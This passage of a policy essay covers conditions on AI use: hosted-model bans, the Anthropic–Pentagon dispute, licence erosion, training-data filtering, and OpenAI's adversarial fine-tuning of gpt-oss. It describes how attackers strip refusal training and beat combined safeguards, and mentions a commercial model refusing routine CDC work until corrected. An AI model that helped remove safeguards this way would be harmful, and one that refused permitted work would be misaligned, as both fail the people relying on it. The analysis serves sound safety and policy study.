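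These rules establish who is using GPT-6 Cyber but not whose computers they are attacking. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay "within the scope that researchers set", which should stop it from straying from an approved test into a neighbouring network. But if a dishonest researcher names a hospital's server as the approved target, the model may have no way to tell that the hospital never agreed. OpenAI could first ask the researcher to show control of the server by putting a particular file on it, a check similar to those used by companies that issue website security certificates. This would not help if the researcher had already broken in.

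Approving particular users can also correct a filter that is too strict for them. A question about a dangerous virus deserves caution when it comes from an anonymous user, but it may be routine for a public health laboratory. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to allow the work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

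### What a ban leaves behind

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The case was a good test of the company's usage terms, which it relies on to deal with political persuasion.

According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI found that the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. The centre's local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists.

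Hosting helped OpenAI link the accounts to the campaigns and close those accounts. If the operators had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no developer would have had accounts to examine or close.

But much of the harm had already happened. Some of the Russian claims had spread far enough for officials to deny them, and about a dozen outlets had published or republished nearly 100 articles under the fake journalists' names. Closing accounts does not remove those articles. The operators could also keep using the older methods they had combined with ChatGPT, such as the front organisation.

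The report does not show how many campaigns OpenAI missed. A fake journalist's request to polish an article can look exactly like a real journalist's, so OpenAI would need other evidence, such as several supposed reporters using the same account. The Iranian campaign's AI-written social media comments seemed to attract little attention, so some of what the ban stopped may have had little effect.

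### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

OpenAI could ban the Russian and Iranian operators without asking anyone. Anthropic's customer in its 2026 dispute was the American military.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its terms for the public and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

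In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon wanted a term that would let it and its contractors use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a danger to national security that the Pentagon can exclude from sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would mean treating the company as essential to national security instead.

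Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to make the transition. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

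### Should a supplier limit what a state may lawfully do?

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the military, not a technology company, should decide how the armed forces fight. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesperson as denying any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The main issue for the Pentagon, then, was who had the authority to forbid these uses.

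The Pentagon also feared depending on a supplier that might object during a war. Its research chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials called in real time. The call could take too long if a commander needed an exception to stop incoming missiles. In court, the government claimed that Anthropic might "pull the plug" because of its ideological views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

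Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports identified this as the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

Anthropic restricted Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare because it had concluded from training and testing that the model was not reliable enough, and a mistake could kill people. It also restricted Claude's use for surveillance, arguing that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. For example, a government might lawfully obtain records of people's movements, purchases and friendships one at a time, then use a model to combine them into profiles of nearly everyone. Anthropic repeatedly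 offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the terms did not suit it.

The reliability argument gives a supplier a better reason to restrict use than the surveillance argument does, because a developer knows things about its model that a buyer does not. Such a restriction is like a missile maker's warning that its guidance system fails in fog. The Pentagon could address the reliability concern by testing the model for use in autonomous weapons, as its own rules would normally require. The surveillance argument is more political. Anthropic has no special authority to decide where the law should change, and it would be better for Congress to decide that for every supplier.

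A company can decline to help with a legal use that it thinks is wrong. An "all lawful uses" term also leaves the government to judge what is lawful, often in secret, much as buyers of American missiles can describe their wars as self-defence. The Pentagon had a reasonable case for choosing a supplier without these restrictions, but a much weaker one for telling unrelated companies to stop dealing with Anthropic.

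### Two designations in two courts

Anthropic challenged the designations separately because disputes under the two laws go to different courts, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. The two courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2–1 |
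| Risk the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, even with good intentions |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | The government should have given one first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |

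The appeals court accepted the California court's reading of the narrower law, so the two results are legally compatible. But the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive and about whether it could act before hearing from Anthropic.

The two courts also emphasised different facts about how AI works. The US District Court for the Northern District of California relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The D.C. Circuit replied that the Pentagon could not use systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions, each of which Anthropic would shape through training (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

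Anthropic could not have switched off Claude during a battle, but it could have trained the next version to refuse certain military requests. The Pentagon and its cloud companies test each version before approving it, so they would probably notice frequent refusals but might miss rare or hidden ones. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. The risk of a hidden flaw is therefore a reason to test all suppliers' models carefully, but only a weak reason to exclude Anthropic.

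Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling. She thought the law covered deceptive or subversive acts and did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

That is the most troubling part of the ruling for anyone who wants conditional approval. If a supplier can lose its government business for insisting on a condition, other suppliers will be reluctant to set one, even one based on sound test results. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told the court that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

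Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon, but the ruling may not be final. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the broader law remains in force.

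### Who runs the computers?

Whoever operates the computers that run a model can see how it is used and stop that use, but the operator may not be the developer. Anthropic can detect some harmful uses of its commercial Claude in real time and sometimes intervene. Outside partners and the Pentagon run the military version, Claude Gov. A monitor gives each Claude Gov request a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the requests or the scores.

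The two restrictions therefore depended on the Pentagon keeping its promises, much as end-use conditions on a missile depend on the buyer. If an officer had used Claude to track thousands of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a journalist or a whistle-blower. An independent auditor with a security clearance could check the logs without showing them to the company, but the Pentagon would have to agree to that as well.

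Even a developer that reads every request may not learn the user's purpose, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example. An analyst who asks a model to match 5,000 names with home addresses could be planning to deliver flood relief or arrest protesters, and the developer usually cannot see how the list is used.

A threat to cut off a powerful customer also works only if the developer has some bargaining power. A shop that has built its customer service around one model may accept restrictions to avoid rebuilding it. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic could keep its model out of the two uses by giving up the customer, but it could not stop the Pentagon from pursuing those uses with another developer's model.

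## What remains of a use restriction once model weights are published?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer filter requests, close accounts or switch the model off. Two kinds of restriction can remain: a licence that forbids certain uses, and training that makes the model refuse some tasks or lack the knowledge to do them.

A licence gives a company with lawyers good reason to avoid forbidden uses. But the terms often get lost when people build on the model, and people who ignore them risk little. Limits built into the weights hold up better if developers kept the dangerous material out of the training data, although a user can still supply it later.

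### How the terms are supposed to travel

A behavioural-use licence, often called a RAIL (Responsible AI License), lets people download, change and share a model but forbids listed uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) argued that such licences could make responsible use legally enforceable, with each developer deciding what counts as responsible for its own system. By the end of 2023, about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted one, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024).

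Suppose a start-up downloads BLOOM, a language model from the research project BigScience, and fine-tunes it to write legal letters. BigScience's licence forbids using the model to harass people or give medical advice, among other things. If the start-up sells its version to a law firm, it must include the same prohibitions in the contract and give the firm a copy of the licence. The firm must do the same if it passes the model on.

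The terms reach the last user only if every holder passes them on. If each did so nine times out of ten, the chance that all five handovers would include the terms would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Meta's Llama licences work similarly but also protect Meta's business. Permissive licences such as the MIT licence, which many programmers use for ordinary software, do not restrict use.

| | BigScience's RAIL | Meta's Llama 2 licence | MIT licence |
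|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | A list in the licence, including harassment and medical advice | A separate policy, including harassment and military use | None |
| What later users must receive | The prohibitions, as enforceable terms, and a copy of the licence | A copy of the licence | The copyright notice and the licence |
| What the developer can do about forbidden use | Restrict it, "remotely or otherwise" | End the licence, after which the user must delete the model | Nothing |
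| Limits on large companies | None | Those with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | None |

BigScience has no practical way to restrict a model on a computer it cannot reach. Meta can end a licence, but it relies on the user to delete the model.

The uses a licence forbids may be unrelated to test results. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues describe an online tool they built that lets developers assemble a licence from 25 clauses, ten of them compulsory. People made 308 licences with it in 14 months, often choosing clauses against disinformation and less often clauses about warfare or physical injury. A developer could choose all of these clauses without ever testing its model. The licence would then look like a conditional approval, even though nobody had shown that the permitted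 uses were safe.

### Licences that protect revenue

Most published models have no use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which nearly 650,000 had a licence. About 12% of those licences restricted how the model could be used, and 61.5% were ordinary open-source licences.

Some developers have changed their policy on use restrictions. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion first restricted its use, then dropped the restrictions and later restored them. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. Its V4-Pro is also under the MIT licence, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026). Someone who dislikes another developer's list of forbidden uses can therefore choose a strong model that has none.

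The new conditions in some leading licences concern money. Moonshot, another Chinese company, lets people download and modify its Kimi K3 model and sell products based on it. But a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Internal use is exempt. As Huxiu explains, a start-up that earned $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models would not need an agreement, while a huge cloud company might need one as soon as it offered K3 to customers.

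Moonshot's newer model, K3.1 Pro, has its own licence, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face shows. So does Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) describes Ergo's licence as more generous than its name suggests, but not open-source.

A condition about revenue is easier to enforce than one about behaviour. A cloud company has to advertise K3 to sell access to it, so Moonshot can easily find out, and the cloud company has money to lose in a lawsuit. Moonshot has already discussed taking up to 30% of such revenue from companies including Microsoft. Someone who uses K3 on a private server to write malware has no reason to advertise it, so Moonshot is less likely to find out.

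### Lost on the way to GitHub

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) give the best measurement of how often licence terms disappear. They collected licence information for about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, then searched Python code on GitHub for the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes".

A model's name may appear only in a programmer's comment, in software that never uses the model. The researchers therefore used a program to analyse the structure of the code and look for any of 11,000 patterns that show the software running a model. They found 136,375 repositories using 6,999 of the models, and scanned those repositories for licences.

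Of 362,424 links between a model and an application whose licences could be classified, 35.5% broke the model's terms. In about 85% of these violations, a model with a machine-learning licence, the kind that often restricts use, was used in software under a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of the links from such models kept a licence of the same kind.

These figures are better evidence of how developers document licenses than of whether people misuse models. An application's code often contains only a model's name and downloads the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs it. That person may still see the original terms on the model's page, and the programmer may never have distributed the weights, so some of these cases may not legally be violations.

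The violation count also depends heavily on what the researchers expect an application to include. Jewitt and colleagues hold that an application must pass on the original terms even when its own code has a different licence. They found a violation rate of only 3.2% when they used the European Union's compatibility rules, which leave out the special machine-learning licences.

Still, the study is discouraging for anyone who wants conditions to reach the final user, because an application's licence usually doesn't mention the model's forbidden uses. Carelessness probably explains much of this, since the researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the violations.

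Licence terms also tend to loosen when people adapt one model into another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences generally drifted from restrictive ones, such as those of Llama and Google's Gemma, to permissive ones. The study suggests that pressure to be open influences developers more than fear of legal action does.

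### Could a developer sue?

To enforce a use restriction, a developer would first have to discover the forbidden use. McDuff and colleagues point out that automated tools can detect when software includes a licensed model but are much worse at detecting what people do with the model. Developers can try to hide a "fingerprint" in a model or a watermark in its output. If these marks survive, they identify the model but not the user's purpose.

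The developer would then have to find the user and persuade a court that the restriction binds them. According to McDuff and colleagues, courts had not tested these clauses as of May 2025.

In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, in 2008, an American appeals court held that someone who broke the conditions of an open-source software licence could be infringing copyright. A person had written the code in that case, but a model's weights are numbers that a training program sets, so it is unclear whether copyright protects them.

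If it does not, the developer may have to rely on contract law. A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, and some holders of a model may never have agreed to one. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after Meta had begun sharing them with approved researchers. People who downloaded that copy did not have to accept Meta's terms.

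### Llama and the Chinese army

The best-known breach of a use restriction involved a later copy of Llama. Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers had adapted a Llama model with 13 billion parameters into ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions (Dawn, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta’s Llama*, 2024). The researchers, who described ChatBIT in a paper that June, came from three institutions, two of which are part of the Chinese army's main research academy.

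SiliconANGLE's *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use* (2024) notes that Meta's terms did not allow military use. Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered, given how much China was spending on AI. Meta could not switch off the chatbot, ChatBIT, and a lawsuit in China against part of the Chinese army would have had little chance of success.

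Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta’s Llama* quotes William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, who told Reuters that he didn't see how anyone could keep China out of "the cookie jar."

Within days of the report, Meta changed its policy to let American government agencies and defence contractors use Llama, a move that RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, cites as a case of a company setting its principles aside. The ban had therefore constrained American contractors, whose lawyers would have told them to respect it, but it did not stop the Chinese researchers, the users Meta had most reason to worry about.

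The case is evidence that people can openly break a licence without much consequence. The paper does not prove that the Chinese army ever put ChatBIT into service, and a model of that size would have had limited military value. Outsiders know about ChatBIT because the researchers published their work, so the case does not show how many others have broken a licence without disclosing it.

### Leaving knowledge out

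A restriction built into the weights applies whether or not users read the licence. The most common one is refusal training, but further training can remove it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a deeper restriction by removing dangerous material from the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and tried to keep them from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon.

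They first searched the training text for words, such as "pathogen", that were common in papers on dangerous biology. In one version, a small language model then selected which documents to remove from those with at least two of these words. In the strictest version, they removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the main training set. Even with the small model, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

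The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense, but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. In one format, they did no better than guessing. The researchers had removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, because always picking the longest answer could score 46% on the original test.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models remained resistant after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the rival safeguards. Filtering is therefore useful for a company that wants to adapt a model to its own documents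 without accidentally making it more dangerous.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not very much, since anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands. They think good training data may be harder to get. The test and related documents used in their study cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information at the time of use. They wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models, with each question, a summary of a scientific paper containing the answer, and the filtered models could then answer well. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts how a model processes dangerous text, helped here. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text. This failure of filtering is less serious than it first appears, because someone who has already found the right paper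 may need less help from a model.

A filtered model comes closer to satisfying the inability argument than one with refusal training, because its safety does not depend on anyone keeping a promise. But filtering withholds the same knowledge from vaccine researchers as from terrorists. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a hosted model could filter its training data and then give trusted users access to a database of the missing material. This would not work as a condition on published weights, since anyone who holds them can attach a database.

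The models in the study were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the tests covered facts rather than the practical skill of making a weapon. Filtering seems to work less well for general behaviour. For example, models trained on text without insults can still learn to be insulting.

### Moonshot's cuts

Moonshot, a large developer, has since tried a similar approach with hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training before publishing it, because it did not want the release to advance what freely available models could do.

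| Model | Share of real software flaws exploited in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only 9.5 points, or about a sixth, of what would have been a 57.2-point gain over K3, so the released model is still far better at these tasks than its predecessor.

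A likely reason is that finding and exploiting a flaw takes much the same skill as fixing one. A developer can remove papers about a virus from the training data and still have a good general model, but it can't remove most knowledge of programming from a model that it wants to sell to programmers. Filtering training data is therefore more promising as a safeguard against biological weapons than against hacking.

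How much training data the developer removes also matters. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, an open-weight model published in August 2025. The remaining half was probably enough to learn from, since the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

### Testing the worst version

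Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI made a dangerous version of it to see what an attacker could do with the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They were trying to measure g in the earlier inequality, Sₜ + g < T. This is the amount that a better-equipped person could add to a test score, which most evaluators have to guess.

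OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could raise the model to the High capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also examines whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

To answer the first question, the researchers compared their altered models with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the High level. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. The two did about equally well on four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. In cybersecurity, o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

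The extra training helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and teaching the model to search the web. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and web searches rarely helped with them. The model mostly failed at those tasks for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a good idea too soon, and a few hundred practice challenges did not fix that.

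For the second question, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. The altered version usually scored highest, but the researchers had not given the other models the same harmful training, so those models could have been more dangerous than their scores suggested.

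OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model had not reached the High level, and OpenAI published the weights. Testing the altered model was a better basis for that decision than counting how often the original model refused, because OpenAI used stronger training methods than most attackers have. The scores were still a lower bound, and the researchers acknowledge that more varied training data, better supporting software or more training on the missing biology might have raised them. People will also keep finding better ways to retrain gpt-oss, and OpenAI cannot recall the weights if one of them works.

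Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in the second question. Suppose a score of 60 marks the High level and the best open-weight model scores 45. If five developers in turn each publish a model that scores 3 points higher than the last, each can truthfully say that its release adds little, yet the fifth model reaches 60. A developer therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison with what is already available.

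### Weights and missiles

Arms suppliers also depend on promises from buyers they do not control, and those promises are most reliable when the supplier can count the weapons or withhold something the buyer needs. A developer that publishes model weights gives up most of these advantages.

| | Exported missile | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | An owner who gives a missile away no longer has it | An owner who shares the weights still has them |
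| Identification | Each missile has a serial number | All copies are identical until someone changes them, and a hidden mark may not survive the changes |
| Inspection | The buyer agrees to visits before delivery | The developer does not know where the copies are |
| Recall | The supplier can ask for a missile back and check that it has returned | Nobody can confirm that a user has deleted every copy |
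| Dependence | The buyer may need parts, repairs and more missiles | The user needs computers and electricity, which other companies sell |

The rules on transfer also differ. A government must ask the United States before giving away American missiles, whereas a behavioural-use licence usually lets the holder give the model to anyone as long as the terms go with it. Even if every holder complied, the developer would have no opportunity to refuse a transfer.

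Like complicated weapons, the largest models are hard to use without support. At one byte each, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, so a user would need about 20 AI chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the model. Most people will pay a cloud company to run it instead, and that company can enforce the developer's terms much as the developer of a hosted model can.

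Cloud companies' rules help with ordinary criminals and small companies, but an army can buy its own chips, and smaller models run on a single computer. A customer who dislikes one cloud company's rules can also take the same weights to another.

Developers also keep some influence over users who want the next version. If people broke the terms of one model, its developer could withhold the weights of the next one. But this would punish everyone who had obeyed the terms, and those who broke them would still have the old model. Building a limit into the weights, as O'Brien and colleagues did, is closer to what the United States reportedly did when it altered the rocket launchers it sent to Ukraine.

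### The case for publishing anyway

Publishing weights also has benefits. O'Brien and colleagues list greater transparency, open research and less concentration of power. They published their own models so that other researchers could study the effects of filtering. This research would be much harder with a hosted model, which the developer might change or withdraw.

When Amazon (2026) announced Ergo, it said that customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. A hospital could run a model on its own hardware to keep patients' records in the building. It would also be safe from a supplier that raised its prices or objected to how it used the model, as the Pentagon feared Anthropic might. The independence that benefits these users also makes a licence hard to enforce.

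Supporters of open-source software object to use restrictions on principle, because one of the four freedoms they defend is the freedom to run a program for any purpose. They can also argue that a restriction inconveniences honest users and does little to stop the rest, and the Llama case supports that argument.

Another argument for publishing is that people who want a dangerous model can already get one. Whether they can depends on how far the best open-weight models are behind the best hosted ones. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, finds a gap of about four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The gap may be smaller on public tests because developers can more easily prepare their models for tests they can see.

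The argument is convincing for a model that is no better than those already available. Refusing to publish another model like gpt-oss would have done little to stop an attacker who could download one from DeepSeek. The argument does not justify releasing the best open-weight model, because that release makes the ability available. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was roughly in that position on general ability, although the released model scored below DeepSeek's in Moonshot's own hacking test.

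The short gap also limits what restrictions on hosted models can achieve. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026. If open-weight models followed four to ten months behind in that area too, one could have similar abilities between January and July 2027, without OpenAI's filters or identity checks. The gap may be longer for hacking than for general ability, especially if other developers make cuts like Moonshot's. The restrictions on Astra give software companies some time to use it to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers can download a similar model.

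## Can general testing and approval for a stated use be combined?

A regulator could combine them in two steps. It would first use a general test to decide whether and how a developer may release a model. It would then decide separately whether to approve the model for particular uses, such as choosing which emergency patients a hospital should see first.

In the first step, testers would look for dangers that don't depend on how honest customers use the model. They would fine-tune it, give it good tools and test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. They would also try to get past the developer's safeguards. The results would limit how widely the developer could release the model.

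| What the testers find | Widest release allowed |
|---|---|
| Even a fine-tuned version stays well below the dangerous level | Published weights |
| The model could be dangerous, but the safeguards withstand expert attackers | Hosted, for the public |
| The safeguards are enough only if the developer also checks who the users are | Hosted, for approved users |
| The safeguards are inadequate | None, and the developer must secure the weights |

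*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a similar system, in which an independent body would certify each model's access tier based on published evaluations.

In the second step, anyone who wants to use the model for a sensitive purpose would have to show that the finished system works for that purpose. The general test can't establish this because, as the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) explains, performance also depends on how and where people deploy the system. Low-risk uses, such as writing birthday invitations, could skip this step.

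Passing the first step would mean much less than general certification, since it would cover only the dangers the testers looked for. A model that was safe to publish might still give terrible medical advice.

*ARC* (2026), a draft scheme for robots, has a similar structure. The robot's AI model must first pass safety tests, and then independent evaluators test the whole system. Its sequel, *ARC-2* (2026), describes the result as a profile of eight abilities, each scored from 0 to 1,000, with minimum scores for some settings such as healthcare. A hospital would learn more from this profile than from an average score. The European Union's separate tracks for models and their uses are also close to the two-step design, but a provider doesn't need a certificate before releasing a model.

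### How aviation divides the work

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design separately from the airline that flies it. The manufacturer gets a type certificate for the design. Even this certificate has conditions, because it includes the aircraft's operating limitations, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Type certificate*.

An airline that buys the aircraft needs its own permission to operate it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Contents of operations specifications*, a scheduled airline must have a document that lists each aircraft by serial number, the airports the airline may use, the kinds of flight it may operate and the limits on its routes. It may not fly an unlisted aircraft or use an unlisted airport. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Certifications, authorizations, and prohibitions* forbids companies to advertise flights the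 FAA has not authorised them to operate. A similar rule for AI could stop a company from selling a model as a hospital tool if the model had passed only the general test.

An aircraft manufacturer can transfer the type certificate for a design to another company, but an airline that buys a used aircraft still needs permission to fly it. Similarly, a finding about a model's weights could stay valid if another company acquired them, while approval for a hospital to use the model would apply only to that hospital.

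The FAA also has rules for redesigned aircraft. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength or reliability. For a major change, the manufacturer must show that the new design and everything it affects meet the rules. If the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

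The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) tightened these rules because manufacturers were designing fewer aircraft from scratch and making more changes to old ones, and small approved changes had added up to large differences from the original aircraft. The agency now considers each change together with earlier ones. It always treats a change as significant if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold, and a significant change generally has to meet current standards. This would be a good test for AI too. If a certifier assumed that a model could not send emails and the developer then connected it to an email account, the assumption would no longer hold, even though the weights were the same.

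These rules do not always work. In 2017 the FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX as a modified version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. Boeing had made one piece of flight-control software more powerful during development, but the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements learned of this only after the first of two crashes, which together killed 346 people.

Aviation's system is a poor fit for models that change often. An application to change an airliner's design can stay open for five years, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra by November. Aircraft engineers can also identify the parts that a change does not affect. New seats do not alter the engines, so the FAA can keep applying older standards to the engines. But fine-tuning a model to write better letters might also make it more willing to explain how to make a poison.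 Certifiers could approve a range of updates in advance, as the FDA does for some medical devices, but they would need automated tests to check most of those updates.

### How often must the conditions hold?

Hardly any condition holds all the time, so a certifier has to decide how many lapses to accept. Let p be the share of use in which the conditions hold. Let A be the risk when they hold and B the risk when they don't, where risk means the chance that a single use ends in a serious failure. The overall risk is:

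> p × A + (1 − p) × B

If the certifier will accept a risk of at most r, which is above A and below B, the conditions must hold in at least this share of use:

> p = (B − r) ÷ (B − A)

Suppose the risk is 0.1% inside the conditions and 5% outside them, and the limit on overall risk is 0.5%. The conditions must then hold in at least about 92% of use (4.5 ÷ 4.9). If they held in only 90%, the overall risk would be 0.59%, above the limit.

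| Change to the example | Share of use in which the conditions must hold |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| The system never fails inside the conditions | 90% |
| The risk outside the conditions falls to 2.5% | 83% |
| The risk outside the conditions rises to 20% | 98% |

Eliminating every failure under the stated conditions would help little, because about four-fifths of the failures at the limit come from the 8% of use outside those conditions. The developer would gain more by making the model safer when people ignore the conditions, for instance by leaving dangerous knowledge out of its training.

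The certifier also needs a good estimate of p. A developer can get one from the logs of a hosted model, and a hospital can check a sample of its cases, but nobody can do this for a model that anyone can download. A cautious certifier would therefore set p to zero and allow publication only if the risk outside the conditions was acceptable, so the decision would depend entirely on the general test.

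The rule doesn't adequately guard against rare catastrophes because it counts every serious failure equally. A limit of 0.5% allows 5,000 failures in a million uses. A certifier might accept 5,000 badly drafted contracts but not a single use that helped someone start an epidemic. The general test therefore needs a separate limit for catastrophes.

The rule also doesn't account for people who look for copies without controls because they want to misuse the model. Suppose that 95% of a million uses are controlled and 100 of the million are malicious. About five of the malicious uses would be on uncontrolled copies if malicious users behaved like everyone else, but all 100 would be if they all sought out those copies. The developer could raise p by signing up more honest customers, but this would not stop any of the malicious uses.

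### One model in three settings

Suppose a model does well enough in the general test that its developer is allowed to publish the weights. The developer publishes them and also offers a hosted writing assistant. A hospital then uses the model in a triage tool that suggests which patients to treat first.

| | Hosted writing assistant | Hospital triage tool | Published download |
|---|---|---|---|
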